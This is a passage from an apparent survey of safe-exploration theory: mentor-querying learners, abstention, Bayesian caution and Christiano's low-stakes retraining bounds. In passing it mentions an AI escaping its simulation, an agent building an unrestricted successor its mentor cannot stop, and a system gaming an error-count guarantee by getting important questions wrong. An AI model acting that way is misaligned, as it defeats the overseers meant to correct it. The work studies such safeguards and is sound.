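With ε = 0.1%, for example, the chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 0.7%. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, even though that meant he might miss a large benefit.

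The theorem gives no deadline, so destruction might come only after any period that matters in practice. It also applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, including ones where the next jump leads to heaven. An agent that can rule out such environments in advance need not try everything, but it then depends on that knowledge being correct. A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring once the likely gain no longer justifies the risk. It then gives up asymptotic optimality, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

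## Can asking for help prevent irreversible mistakes?

A learner with another source of information can find out that an action is dangerous without trying it. Early models let the learner practise where its mistakes do no harm. Later models let it ask a mentor (a trusted person or policy) what to do.

### Practising where mistakes are harmless

In 2016, Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey described two bandit models with catastrophic actions on a forum for AI alignment research. In the first, *Online Learning 2*, the learner explores before deployment. It may choose catastrophic actions while exploring, because they happen only in a simulation or human overseers merely evaluate them. It then picks one expert to follow in deployment.

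An expert's payoff is its reward minus the ratio of its catastrophe risk to the risk tolerance, τ. If the largest reward is 1 and τ is one in a million, payoffs range from −1,000,000 to 1. A standard bandit method needs a number of trials that grows with the square of this range, because dangerous inputs may be too rare to appear in a small sample.

Taylor and Carey's learner therefore practises on inputs it suspects are dangerous. It starts with a guess at which inputs cause each expert's catastrophes, and this guess must contain a "grain of truth". If an input causes 10% of an expert's catastrophes, the guess must give it a probability of at least 10%/a, where a is a known number. The learner corrects for seeing dangerous inputs too often, and it caps the penalty for risk at a level that depends on a instead of τ. With a = 100 and a tolerated regret of 0.1, the cap is 110, and the number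 of trials falls by a factor of about 80 million.

The cap does no harm because the model assumes that some expert never risks a catastrophe. The best payoff is then at least 0, so an expert within 0.1 of the best has an average penalty below 1.1, which means its risk is below 1.1 in a million per decision.

The difficulty is finding a guess with a grain of truth for every expert and input. *Online Learning 2* also points out that the method fails if the AI system can escape from its simulation, since mistakes during exploration would then affect the real world.

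The second model has no separate exploration phase, and an adversary chooses the rewards and risks in each round. The learner selects an action and then either deploys it or has it checked. A check reveals the action's reward and risk but earns nothing. The learner must have an estimate of how often each action needs checking, and these estimates may be too high (within limits) but not too low. Over T rounds, regret and the number of checks are then both of order T^(5/6), or about 100,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

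Rewards add up to at most a million, so a regret of 100,000 limits the total penalty for risk to 1.1 million. With a tolerance of one in a billion, the total risk of catastrophe is at most about 0.1%. But both models require someone to measure the risk of actions that the learner has not actually taken.

### Advice instead of measured risks

Plaut and colleagues, who judge a learner by its chance of surviving all T rounds, don't require any measurement of risk. In each round of their model:

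1. The learner receives an input, such as an X-ray.
2. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does the same.
3. The payoff is the chance that this action avoids a catastrophe. The learner never sees it.

The payoffs are hidden because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. The mentor's answers are the learner's only feedback.

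Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's survival probability minus the logarithm of the learner's. If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the learner survives with probability 98%, regret is about 0.01. Both the learner's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help should tend to zero as the horizon T grows.

Total regret is lower in longer games because the learner knows T in advance and is more careful from the first round if the game will be long. Regret doesn't fall during a game, since a round in which the learner does worse than the mentor can only add to it.

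The learner also needs a way to apply advice to new inputs, because it may never see the same input twice. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning the mentor's advice for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. Formally, suppose the mentor recommended an action for input x′. Taking that action for input x, instead of the mentor's own action for x, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

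For example, suppose the mentor says a doctor can ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

### Why asking is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even with a perfectly safe mentor and local generalisation. Their proof uses two actions and random inputs between 0 and 1. It divides this range into many equal sections, and a coin flip decides which action is safe in each. The other action is harmless at the section's edges, but its risk rises steadily towards the middle, as fast as local generalisation allows.

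Advice about one section gives the learner no information about the others. In a section where the learner has never asked for help, it can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time.

Suppose there are 100 million rounds and a million sections, L is 1, and the learner asks 10,000 questions. At least 99% of the sections then contain no question. The learner makes about 50 million wrong choices, each with an average risk of 1 in 4 million. These risks add up to about 12.5, so the chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

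The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With too few sections, the learner can ask about all of them. With too many, the wrong action is almost harmless, because its risk has no room to rise. For Q questions in T rounds, √(QT) sections work well and give a regret of about

(L/8) · √(T/Q).

If the share of rounds with questions tends to zero, T/Q grows without limit, and so does regret. The probability of survival therefore tends to zero in the worst case.

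The mentor's rule in this proof is extremely complicated, since it can switch between actions a million times. The proof therefore doesn't apply if the mentor's rule belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

But a simple class of mentor rules is not sufficient without local generalisation. Suppose that any difference from the mentor's action always causes a catastrophe, and that the mentor takes an unusual action in only one of the million sections. These rules are just intervals, which have a VC dimension of 2. If the learner asks 10,000 questions, it has at most a 1% chance of finding that section. About 100 of the 100 million inputs fall into it, and the learner fails if it takes the usual action there. It will almost certainly fail if it tries the unusual action somewhere else.

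### Follow Hedge, but ask when the input is unfamiliar

If the mentor's rule comes from a learnable class and local generalisation holds, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the adversary is smoothed. As in agnostic online learning, the algorithm replaces the class with a finite team of rules and runs Hedge on that team. For inputs with n dimensions, each round has these steps:

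1. With a small probability p, ask the mentor. Lower the weights of the rules that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, draw a rule using Hedge's probabilities, and look at the action it proposes.
3. Search a list of earlier inputs for which the mentor chose that same action. If none of them is within a distance of r, ask the mentor and add the input and the answer to the list.
4. If there is one within that distance, take the proposed action.

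The random questions in step 1 limit the number of mistakes, meaning rounds in which the proposed action differs from the mentor's. Matteo Russo and colleagues proved in 2024 that when Hedge gets feedback only with probability p, its regret against N rules is at most (ln N)/p². The mentor's rule is in the class, so some rule on the team makes no mistakes (or very few, if the team only approximates the class). The regret bound is therefore essentially a bound on mistakes.

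The distance test limits how much risk each mistake can add. Whenever the learner acts without asking, the mentor has recommended the same action for an input at most r away. By local generalisation, the added risk is at most Lr, even if Hedge is completely wrong about this input.

Total regret, measured as added risk, is at most the number of mistakes times the risk each one adds. For one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the algorithm sets p to 0.1 and r to 0.0001. If we ignore ln N and L, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes and each adds at most 0.0001, so regret is about 0.01. The learner asks roughly 100,000 questions at random. The distance test adds far fewer, because only about 10,000 points fit between 0 and 1 if they must be at least 0.0001 apart.

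For a class of Littlestone dimension 1, ln N is about 15, so including the ignored factors raises the bound on regret from 0.01 to about 0.15 if L is 1.

A longer horizon reduces both regret and the share of rounds with questions. For one dimension, without the extra factors, the rates are:

| Rounds | Total regret | Questions | Share of rounds with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 320 | 32% |
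| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 32 million | 3% |

The learner doesn't need to know L or how smooth the adversary is. With more than two actions, it runs one copy of the algorithm for each action, which multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

### Why more dimensions require more questions

In n dimensions, total regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithms and other factors. For a million rounds, these rates give:

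| Dimensions | Total regret | Share of rounds with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 72% |

The rates get worse because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. With examples spaced 0.1 apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about ten, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about ten billion. The algorithm therefore has to accept more distant examples as familiar. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, r is about 0.27, so a single mistake can add a risk of 0.27 if L is 1.

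Reducing the share of questions to 10% in ten dimensions would take about 10⁴² rounds. An X-ray image has thousands of pixels, so the guarantee is useful in practice only if a few numbers can describe everything that matters for safety.

### Thresholds become learnable

In ordinary online learning, an adversary can use bisection to make thresholds with real-valued cut-offs impossible to learn. Plaut and colleagues show that a learner with a mentor can handle these thresholds, even if the adversary chooses every input exactly.

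Their method for this case divides the line into short buckets instead of using Hedge. The learner asks the mentor about the first input in each bucket and repeats the answer for later inputs in the same bucket. Once a bucket has been in use for a certain number of rounds, the learner splits it in half and asks again.

With L = 1 and 20,000 initial buckets between 0 and 1, total regret over a million rounds is at most 0.01, and the learner asks at most 100,000 questions. These figures include all constants.

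Bisection fails here because it causes mistakes only near the cut-off. The mentor recommends a different action on each side, and by local generalisation both actions are almost equally safe for inputs near the cut-off. The adversary can still make the learner choose the wrong action many times, but each mistake adds less risk as the inputs get closer to the cut-off.

Whether a mentor helps with every class of finite VC dimension against an unrestricted adversary is still an open question.

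### When actions affect later situations

Avoiding catastrophe is usually not the only goal. A surgical robot that never moves is safe but useless. The first paper therefore ended with the open problem of whether a learner can earn high rewards while asking few questions when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) answer yes in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They study Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and affects the next state. The learner may be unable to leave some states, and nobody resets it.

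Regret compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. As in policy regret, the mentor follows its own path, so a learner that enters a trap on its first move is still compared with a mentor that avoided the trap.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Take any online learner that normally sees the right answer in every round. Ask the mentor in about k of the T rounds, chosen at random, and train the learner only on those. They are a random sample, so the total number of mistakes is on average at most T/k times the learner's bound for k rounds.
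2. **From few mistakes to no catastrophe.** Add the distance test, so that the learner asks whenever the mentor has not recommended its proposed action for a nearby state. Each remaining mistake then adds only a small risk.
3. **From no catastrophe to high reward.** Keep the algorithm unchanged. Its regret in rewards over T steps is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem.

For example, suppose states are one-dimensional, the mentor's rule comes from a class of Littlestone dimension 1, and L is 1. Over a million steps, the learner asks about 32,000 random questions and counts a state as familiar if it is within 0.001 of a suitable earlier one. The Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most one mistake with constant feedback, so the first reduction gives at most about 32 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.032. The third reduction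 then limits the lost reward to about 32,000, or 3% of the largest possible total.

The third reduction is surprising because a learner can be safe in a particular environment without earning a high payoff. It works because the learner never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. Its safety guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, and in the proof we can choose these functions to represent the chance of reaching any set of states.

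To use this, Plaut and colleagues divide regret into two parts. One part compares the learner's actions with the mentor's in the states the learner reaches. The other measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. If local generalisation also holds for how actions lead to new states, each small departure from the mentor's advice changes the probabilities of later states only slightly. Together, these changes can reduce the expected reward at any step by at most the regret in the catastrophe problem, so the loss over T steps is at most T times that regret.

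In n dimensions, regret in rewards and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms and other factors. A 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent but applies to environments where the learner can always recover from its mistakes. In this comparison, having a mentor makes up for the loss of recoverability, at least in terms of growth rate.

For the catastrophe problem alone, the new algorithm asks fewer questions than the first paper's. Over a million rounds, the share of rounds with questions falls from 10% to about 3% in one dimension and from 72% to about 53% in ten. The regret rate in one dimension rises from 0.01 to 0.03. But the example above includes the logarithmic factor, which raised the older bound to 0.15, so the new algorithm has better guarantees there for both questions and regret.

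High dimensions are still a problem. With ten dimensions, the learner needs about 10²² steps to reduce the share of steps on which it asks for help to 10%. At a million steps per second, that would take more than 300 million years.

### Is the mentor safe enough?

Both papers compare the learner with the mentor, so the learner can be only about as safe as the mentor. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million risk per round, its chance of surviving a million rounds is 37%. A learner with a regret of 0.01 then has about a 36% chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

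The mentor must also follow a fixed rule and answer before the learner has to act. A tired doctor may break the first condition by giving different answers about identical X-rays, and a backup driver may break the second by taking several seconds to understand a situation that requires braking at once. Answering 100,000 questions at one minute each would also take the mentor about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The 720,000 questions for ten dimensions would take about seven years.

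### Can the learner recognise unfamiliar situations?

Local generalisation depends on how one measures distance. Prescriptions for 10 mg and 100 mg of a drug differ by one character, but one may be safe and the other lethal. A learner that measured distance by counting changed characters would treat the second prescription as familiar and fail to ask for help.

A better measure of distance would place the two prescriptions far apart. The learner doesn't need to know how to describe situations this way, but it does need to find the distance from a new situation to the nearest relevant earlier one. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for inputs unlike those seen before, which nobody knows how to build. In rounds where the detector fails, the limit on how bad each mistake can be no longer holds.

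An agent could decide when to ask for help based on its uncertainty about how the world works instead of distance. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), for instance, a Bayesian agent returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimisation risky.

### What if the policy class is wrong?

The learner must be given a class of rules that contains the mentor's rule. When the mentor is a human expert, such a class is hard to write down, and it is even harder to show that its dimension is small. If the class is slightly wrong, the distance test still limits the risk each mistake adds, but there can be many more mistakes. Suppose the best rule in the class disagrees with the mentor in 1% of a million rounds. In the one-dimensional example from the first paper, these 10,000 disagreements can add 0.0001 each, for a total risk of 1 instead of 0.01.

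A larger class is more likely to contain the mentor's rule but increases the computing time. The first algorithm keeps a weight for every rule on its team. For a class of Littlestone dimension 3 and a million rounds, the team can have almost 10¹⁸ rules. Faster methods exist for ordinary smoothed online learning, and Plaut and colleagues expect that these methods can be adapted.

The sequel also assumes that the learner observes the full state, but a car with a blocked camera does not. Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner recorded mentor decisions before it starts, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space. This could greatly reduce the number of questions, provided the records include the situations where a mistake would be irreversible.

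## What can abstention and Bayesian caution achieve?

A learner can avoid a dangerous mistake by not acting, but it needs a rule for when to abstain. One approach has it abstain whenever its data don't determine the answer. Another assigns a probability to each of many possible descriptions of the world and has the learner avoid any action that would be disastrous under a plausible one.

### Never being wrong

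*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that may say "I don't know" but must never give a wrong answer. An adversary picks the inputs, and some rule in a known class fits all the right answers. The learner sees the right answer whenever it says "I don't know", and the aim is to limit how often it does so.

One example is a bar where one regular starts fights and another always prevents them. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner makes a prediction only if all pairs that fit the past evenings agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the outcome then rules out at least one pair. It therefore says "I don't know" at most 89 times. The halving algorithm would make at most six mistakes.

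With N possible rules, a learner that may abstain but never be wrong needs at most N − 1 abstentions, while Halving makes at most log₂ N mistakes. For some classes of rules the difference is exponential. Suppose a machine has 40 switches and starts only if every switch in some unknown set is on. According to Li and colleagues, a learner that predicts "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes for n switches, or 41 here. A learner that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions, or about a million.

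For example, the switches could be arranged in 20 pairs, with the unknown set containing one switch from each pair. If the adversary always turns on one switch per pair, the machine starts only for the correct combination. There are 2²⁰ combinations and each failure rules out just one, so the learner has to abstain almost every time.

Some infinite classes are much easier. Suppose a learner predicts the bills for shopping baskets filled from 100 goods with fixed but unknown prices. If a new basket is a linear combination of earlier ones, the learner can calculate its bill exactly. Otherwise it abstains and learns the bill, which gives it a new equation for the prices. It abstains at most 100 times, because 100 independent equations determine all the prices.

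### What a few mistakes save

In 2010, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum proved in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing k mistakes reduces the number of abstentions to at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k + 1)).

Suppose there are a million rules and one mistake is allowed. The learner predicts the majority answer of the remaining rules if fewer than 1,000 of them give the other answer. Otherwise it abstains, and the correct answer then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If a prediction is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain. From then on the learner abstains whenever the remaining rules disagree, which happens fewer than 1,000 times, so it abstains at most 2,000 times in total.

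| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions needed for a million rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 (Halving) | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where allowing k mistakes is like having k + 1 eggs. With one egg, you have to try every floor from the bottom up, but with two, the first egg can skip floors, so about 14 drops are enough for 100 floors.

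The trade is attractive if a mistake does only limited harm. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the original model as one where a mistake has infinite cost and an abstention has finite cost. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, the first row of the table applies.

### Abstaining on injected inputs

Much of this loss comes from inputs that an adversary chose to be confusing. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets the learner abstain on such inputs without penalty. In its model, clean inputs are i.i.d., but an adversary may inject any number of its own. All labels are correct. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on a clean input, but it is not told which inputs are clean.

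A learner that can abstain can learn real-valued thresholds without making a mistake. It abstains on inputs between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" so far, and answers all others. As with the i.i.d. thresholds earlier, the t-th clean input falls into this gap with probability at most 2/t, and injected inputs can only make the gap smaller. Over 10,000 clean inputs, the learner therefore makes at most about 19 wrong abstentions on average.

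For many other classes, abstaining whenever the surviving rules disagree is too cautious. If a rule may say "yes" on two separate intervals and the second is rarely seen, it could be almost anywhere, and the learner would have to abstain on nearly everything. Goel and colleagues let the learner guess in some of these cases, using its knowledge of the distribution of clean inputs:

1. Calculate the probability that the surviving rules could label several fresh clean inputs in every possible way. This measures how much is left to learn.
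2. Calculate what this probability would become after each possible answer to the current input.
3. If it would stay high after both answers, abstain. This rarely happens with a clean input.
4. Otherwise, predict the answer that leaves the higher probability. A mistake then greatly reduces what is left to learn.

For VC dimension d, this learner makes at most d² log T mistakes and 6d wrong abstentions in expectation. In November, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) reduced the mistakes to the order of d log T in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. For d = 3 and 10,000 rounds, their bounds are 96 mistakes and an average of two wrong abstentions.

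The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the distribution. The learner can't simply estimate it from past data, because, as *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) notes, those data may contain adversarial inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, against an oblivious adversary. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off over T rounds, which is of order T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) wrong abstentions for any α from 0 up to 1. With d = 1 and a million rounds, the learner can have about 1,000 of each, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 wrong abstentions, ignoring constants.

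### Unlimited losses and no mentor

None of these bounds helps if one of the 96 mistakes could do more harm than everything else combined. Liaw and Plaut study this case. In each round, the learner either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner has no mentor, and when it abstains, it learns nothing about the reward the policy would have received.

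The policy works well at one point, the origin, which represents a completely familiar input. Distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The policy's expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the reward can fall only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

Two theorems show why caution is necessary and why it isn't always sufficient.

**A reckless first action can have infinite expected regret.** Suppose inputs are i.i.d. and their average distance from the origin is infinite, as the expected harm was in the earlier example of an untested action. Let the policy's reward at distance r be 1 − Lr. A learner that always acts in the first round then has expected regret of at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite. The proof depends on the average being infinite; if it were 5 and L were 1, one reckless action would add at most 5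 to expected regret.

**If every input is very unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret.** Suppose every input in a game of T rounds is at distance T, and a coin flip decides whether the policy earns 1 everywhere or 1 − Lr at distance r. The learner can't tell which case it is in until it acts. If it never acts, it misses a total reward of T in the good case, but acting even once loses LT − 1 in the bad case. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, its regret averaged over both cases is about 5,000 or more. This construction moves the inputs further away as T grows, so it doesn't apply to a fixed distribution.

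The algorithm acts only where it can afford to be wrong:

1. Draw a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin, and divide it into small cubes.
2. Abstain on every input outside these cubes.
3. Inside a cube, follow the policy and record the average reward.
4. Stop acting in a cube for good once the average is so low that neither noise nor differences within the cube could explain it.

With a million rounds and L = 1, the region has a radius of about 14, so one action inside it can lose at most about 14. The learner causes some harm, but never more than it can make up for over the rest of the game. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only relative to a fixed number of rounds.

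For n-dimensional inputs, regret is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1), plus T times the probability that an input is further away than ln T. This is sublinear for any fixed distribution, but the logarithmic factor is large. In one dimension, ignoring constants, the first term is about 1.9 million after a million rounds, whereas always abstaining has a regret of at most a million. After a billion rounds, the first term is about 0.43 per round.

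The guarantee relies on i.i.d. inputs. An adversary could place every input just outside the trusted region. The learner would then abstain forever, even if the policy would have earned 1 each time. The learner must also know L. If the true L is ten times the assumed value, an action near the edge can lose about 140 instead of 14.

### Delegating when an action might be a trap

Bayesian methods don't need a distance. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and an advisor. In every round, the agent either acts itself or lets the advisor act and observes the advisor's action.

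The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis according to the current probabilities and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses on its list. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the algorithm delegates to the advisor.

Suppose one of two levers earns 1 per round and the other leads to a permanent trap. The agent has one hypothesis for each arrangement. It delegates the first round to the advisor, sees which lever the advisor pulls, drops the wrong hypothesis and acts alone from then on.

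The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability, but it doesn't have to be skilled. Where there are no traps, it can act at random. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up much better than its advisor, unlike a learner that only copies a mentor.

If the agent plans about H rounds ahead, total regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). For H equal to a million, these are about 32,000 and 32. These figures leave out the number of hypotheses, N, which adds a factor of N^(3/2) to the regret bound. With 1,000 hypotheses, regret of 0.1 per round requires planning about 10²² rounds ahead. The agent also drops hypotheses once they become unlikely, and it may enter a trap if it drops the true one. The bound allows for a probability of this that shrinks only like H^(−1/4).

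### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many world-models in which the future may depend on the entire past. Their agent ranks these models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models it kept.

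Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 27% and 3%. A routine plan gets a reward of 0.6 under all of them. A new plan gets 0.9 under the first two and 0 under the third. An ordinary Bayesian agent picks the new plan because its average reward is 0.87. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also picks the new plan, because it considers only the first two models, whose combined probability is 97%. With β = 0.99, the agent must also consider the third model, where the new plan gets 0, so it picks the routine plan.

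Since such an agent rarely explores, a mentor sometimes acts for it. The agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It hands over control if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over control tends to zero, but they don't say how fast.

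Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event in a chosen complexity class, a high enough β ensures, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, that either the mentor causes the event before the agent does or it never happens. The designers don't have to specify the event, but they must set β high enough to cover it.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen simplify this idea in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes worlds with a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could raise its reward only slightly but might lower it a lot.

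If a permanent reward of −L has probability p, the expected average reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan is worth −1 or less. With L = 999, the mentor is certain to take over once p reaches 0.2%.

A mentor also takes over at random times so the agent can see what the mentors achieve. The probability that such a period starts at step t is t^(−1/3), and the periods slowly get longer. For an agent that plans about 100 steps ahead, mentors are in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, 26% after a billion and 4% after a trillion.

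The agent's regret is of order T^(2/3 + ε) for any ε > 0. More precisely, in all but about T^(2/3 + ε) of the first T steps, the agent's expected future reward is at most ε below the best mentor's. Both expectations start from the agent's current position, so, as with asymptotic optimality, a trap that the agent has already entered adds nothing to this regret. The safety guarantee therefore needs a separate theorem.

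That theorem is about simple unprecedented events. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never triggers the event until a mentor has done so. The proof goes as follows:

1. The prior contains every world that a program can simulate, and shorter programs have more weight. One kind of world matches the agent's experience until the event occurs and then pays −L forever.
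2. Such worlds have a share of at least about 2^(−K − C) of the total probability. Past data can't reduce this share much, because the event hasn't happened yet.
3. Right after the event, the expected reward would therefore be −1 or less if L is large enough.
4. The agent acts only if its best action is worth more than −1, so it never picks an action that triggers the event.

Each additional bit doubles the required L. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least 10³⁰. A program that recognises a person's death from camera images would probably be much longer than 100 bits.

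A large L also weakens the performance guarantee. One term in the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Even for L = 999, this term is larger than T for the first 2 × 10²⁰ steps, so the bound is vacuous until then.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the mentors have never cured a certain disease, the agent may be unable to cure it either. Protection also weakens as mentors repeat an event, since an event they have triggered often enough no longer counts as new.

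### What each approach must know beforehand

| Learner | What it must know | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A class that contains a perfect rule | The right answer after each abstention |
| Goel and colleagues | Such a class, and the distribution of clean inputs | Right answers, at least after predictions |
| Liaw and Plaut | A meaningful distance, L, the noise level, and an action that is always safe | None |
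| Kosoy | A finite list that contains the true hypothesis | An advisor that never enters traps |
| Cohen and Hutter | A prior that includes the true world and the true mentor | A safe mentor |
| *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* | A prior that includes the true world, and a large enough L | One or more safe mentors |

The Bayesian methods fail if the prior leaves out the true world, as a short list of hypotheses probably does. The prior in Golden Handcuffs includes every world that a program can simulate, so assuming it includes the true one is mild, but no computer can carry out the calculation. Cohen and Hutter describe a version that covers only events a program can recognise quickly, and Ebtekar and Cohen consider even this very slow.

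They hope that neural networks can approximate such a prior. But the safety proof depends on worlds with tiny probabilities, and an approximation that is accurate on ordinary predictions could still round the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster down to zero, which would remove the protection.

The safety theorems also don't rule out a disaster caused by the mentor. A mentor doesn't need to recognise every dangerous action, but it needs a safe action whenever it takes over. This can be hard if control changes at a random moment, such as halfway through overtaking a lorry. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor may be unable to stop it.

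Abstention needs neither a prior over worlds nor, in Liaw and Plaut's version, a mentor. It does assume that doing nothing is safe in every situation. That is plausible for a system that recommends treatments to a doctor, who can decide without it, but not for a self-driving car on a motorway, where stopping can cause a crash.

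## Can continual retraining keep an AI system's errors within a budget?

A mentor or a safe default action helps only where one exists. Another approach is to accept mistakes, as long as each does little harm and the system learns from them before making many more. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), developed this idea for advanced AI.

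In an early Arbital post, *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano asks what it means for an AI system to predict well. He prefers a regret guarantee to one that assumes i.i.d. data, because real cases rarely follow the training distribution. The comparator class could contain every strategy that a living human could carry out.

The post also describes a loophole. Suppose a system must make no more errors than a human would over 20,000 questions. Half of the questions concern a trivial detail that looks random to people, so the human would get 5,000 of these wrong. The system gets them all right, so it can get 5,000 important questions wrong and still match the human's total, even if the human would have made no mistakes on the important ones.

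Adding comparators built from the system itself can close the loophole. One example is a human who consults the system about the trivial detail and ignores it on everything else. This comparator makes no mistakes, so the system's regret is now 5,000. Christiano still found the solution unsatisfying, because it is strange to need a special rule against such unnatural behaviour.

### The low-stakes argument

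In 2021, Christiano described a setting in which a regret bound would be enough. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions can do much harm before developers retrain the system. Two numbers define it:

- The stakes, ρ, are the most that a single decision can change the expected utility of everything that follows, if the system behaves well from then on.
- The latency, k, is the delay before retraining takes effect. Data from step t can influence decisions only from step t + k onwards.

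The goal is for total utility over T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most the order of ρk√T.

Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y in step t and then acts as an aligned system would in every later step. Let yₜ be the actual output and y*ₜ the output of an aligned system in the same situation. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A system that was aligned from the start would achieve U₁(y*₁). The real system ends up with U_T(y_T). The difference between them is the regret.
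2. Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) equals Uₜ(yₜ), because both describe the same future: the system's real outputs up to step t, and aligned outputs after that.
3. The regret therefore equals the sum of Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all steps. In this sum, each actual value cancels with the next step's aligned value, and only the first and last terms remain.
4. Each term concerns one decision and is at most ρ. If the losses are convex and k is 1, online gradient descent keeps the sum to the order of ρ√T against a fixed comparator. Christiano's target allows a further factor of k for the delay.

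For example, suppose three aligned decisions would be worth 100. The system's first decision lowers this to 96, the second is as good as an aligned one, and the third lowers the value to 95. The regret is 100 − 95 = 5, which is also the sum of the three losses, 4 + 0 + 1.

Like policy regret, this sum includes the later consequences of each decision. Including them requires assuming that ρ is small. If a single decision could lead into a trap, ρ would be as large as everything at stake.

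In practice, nobody can calculate U exactly, because some consequences become visible only after years. Christiano therefore expects to settle for the weaker goal of a system that does as well as an aligned one according to the best available estimates.

### How quickly must retraining happen?

With ρ = 1 and a constant of 1, the bound is k√T, while the largest possible loss is T. The table shows the bound as a share of that maximum.

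| Latency k | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 100% | 100% | 10% |

With a latency of 100, the bound guarantees nothing over 10,000 decisions, because it allows every one of them to be as bad as possible. Over a million decisions, it still allows a loss of 100,000.

A system that makes 1,000 decisions per second and retrains once a day has a latency of about 86 million decisions. Its bound would take roughly 24 million years to fall to 10% of the maximum.

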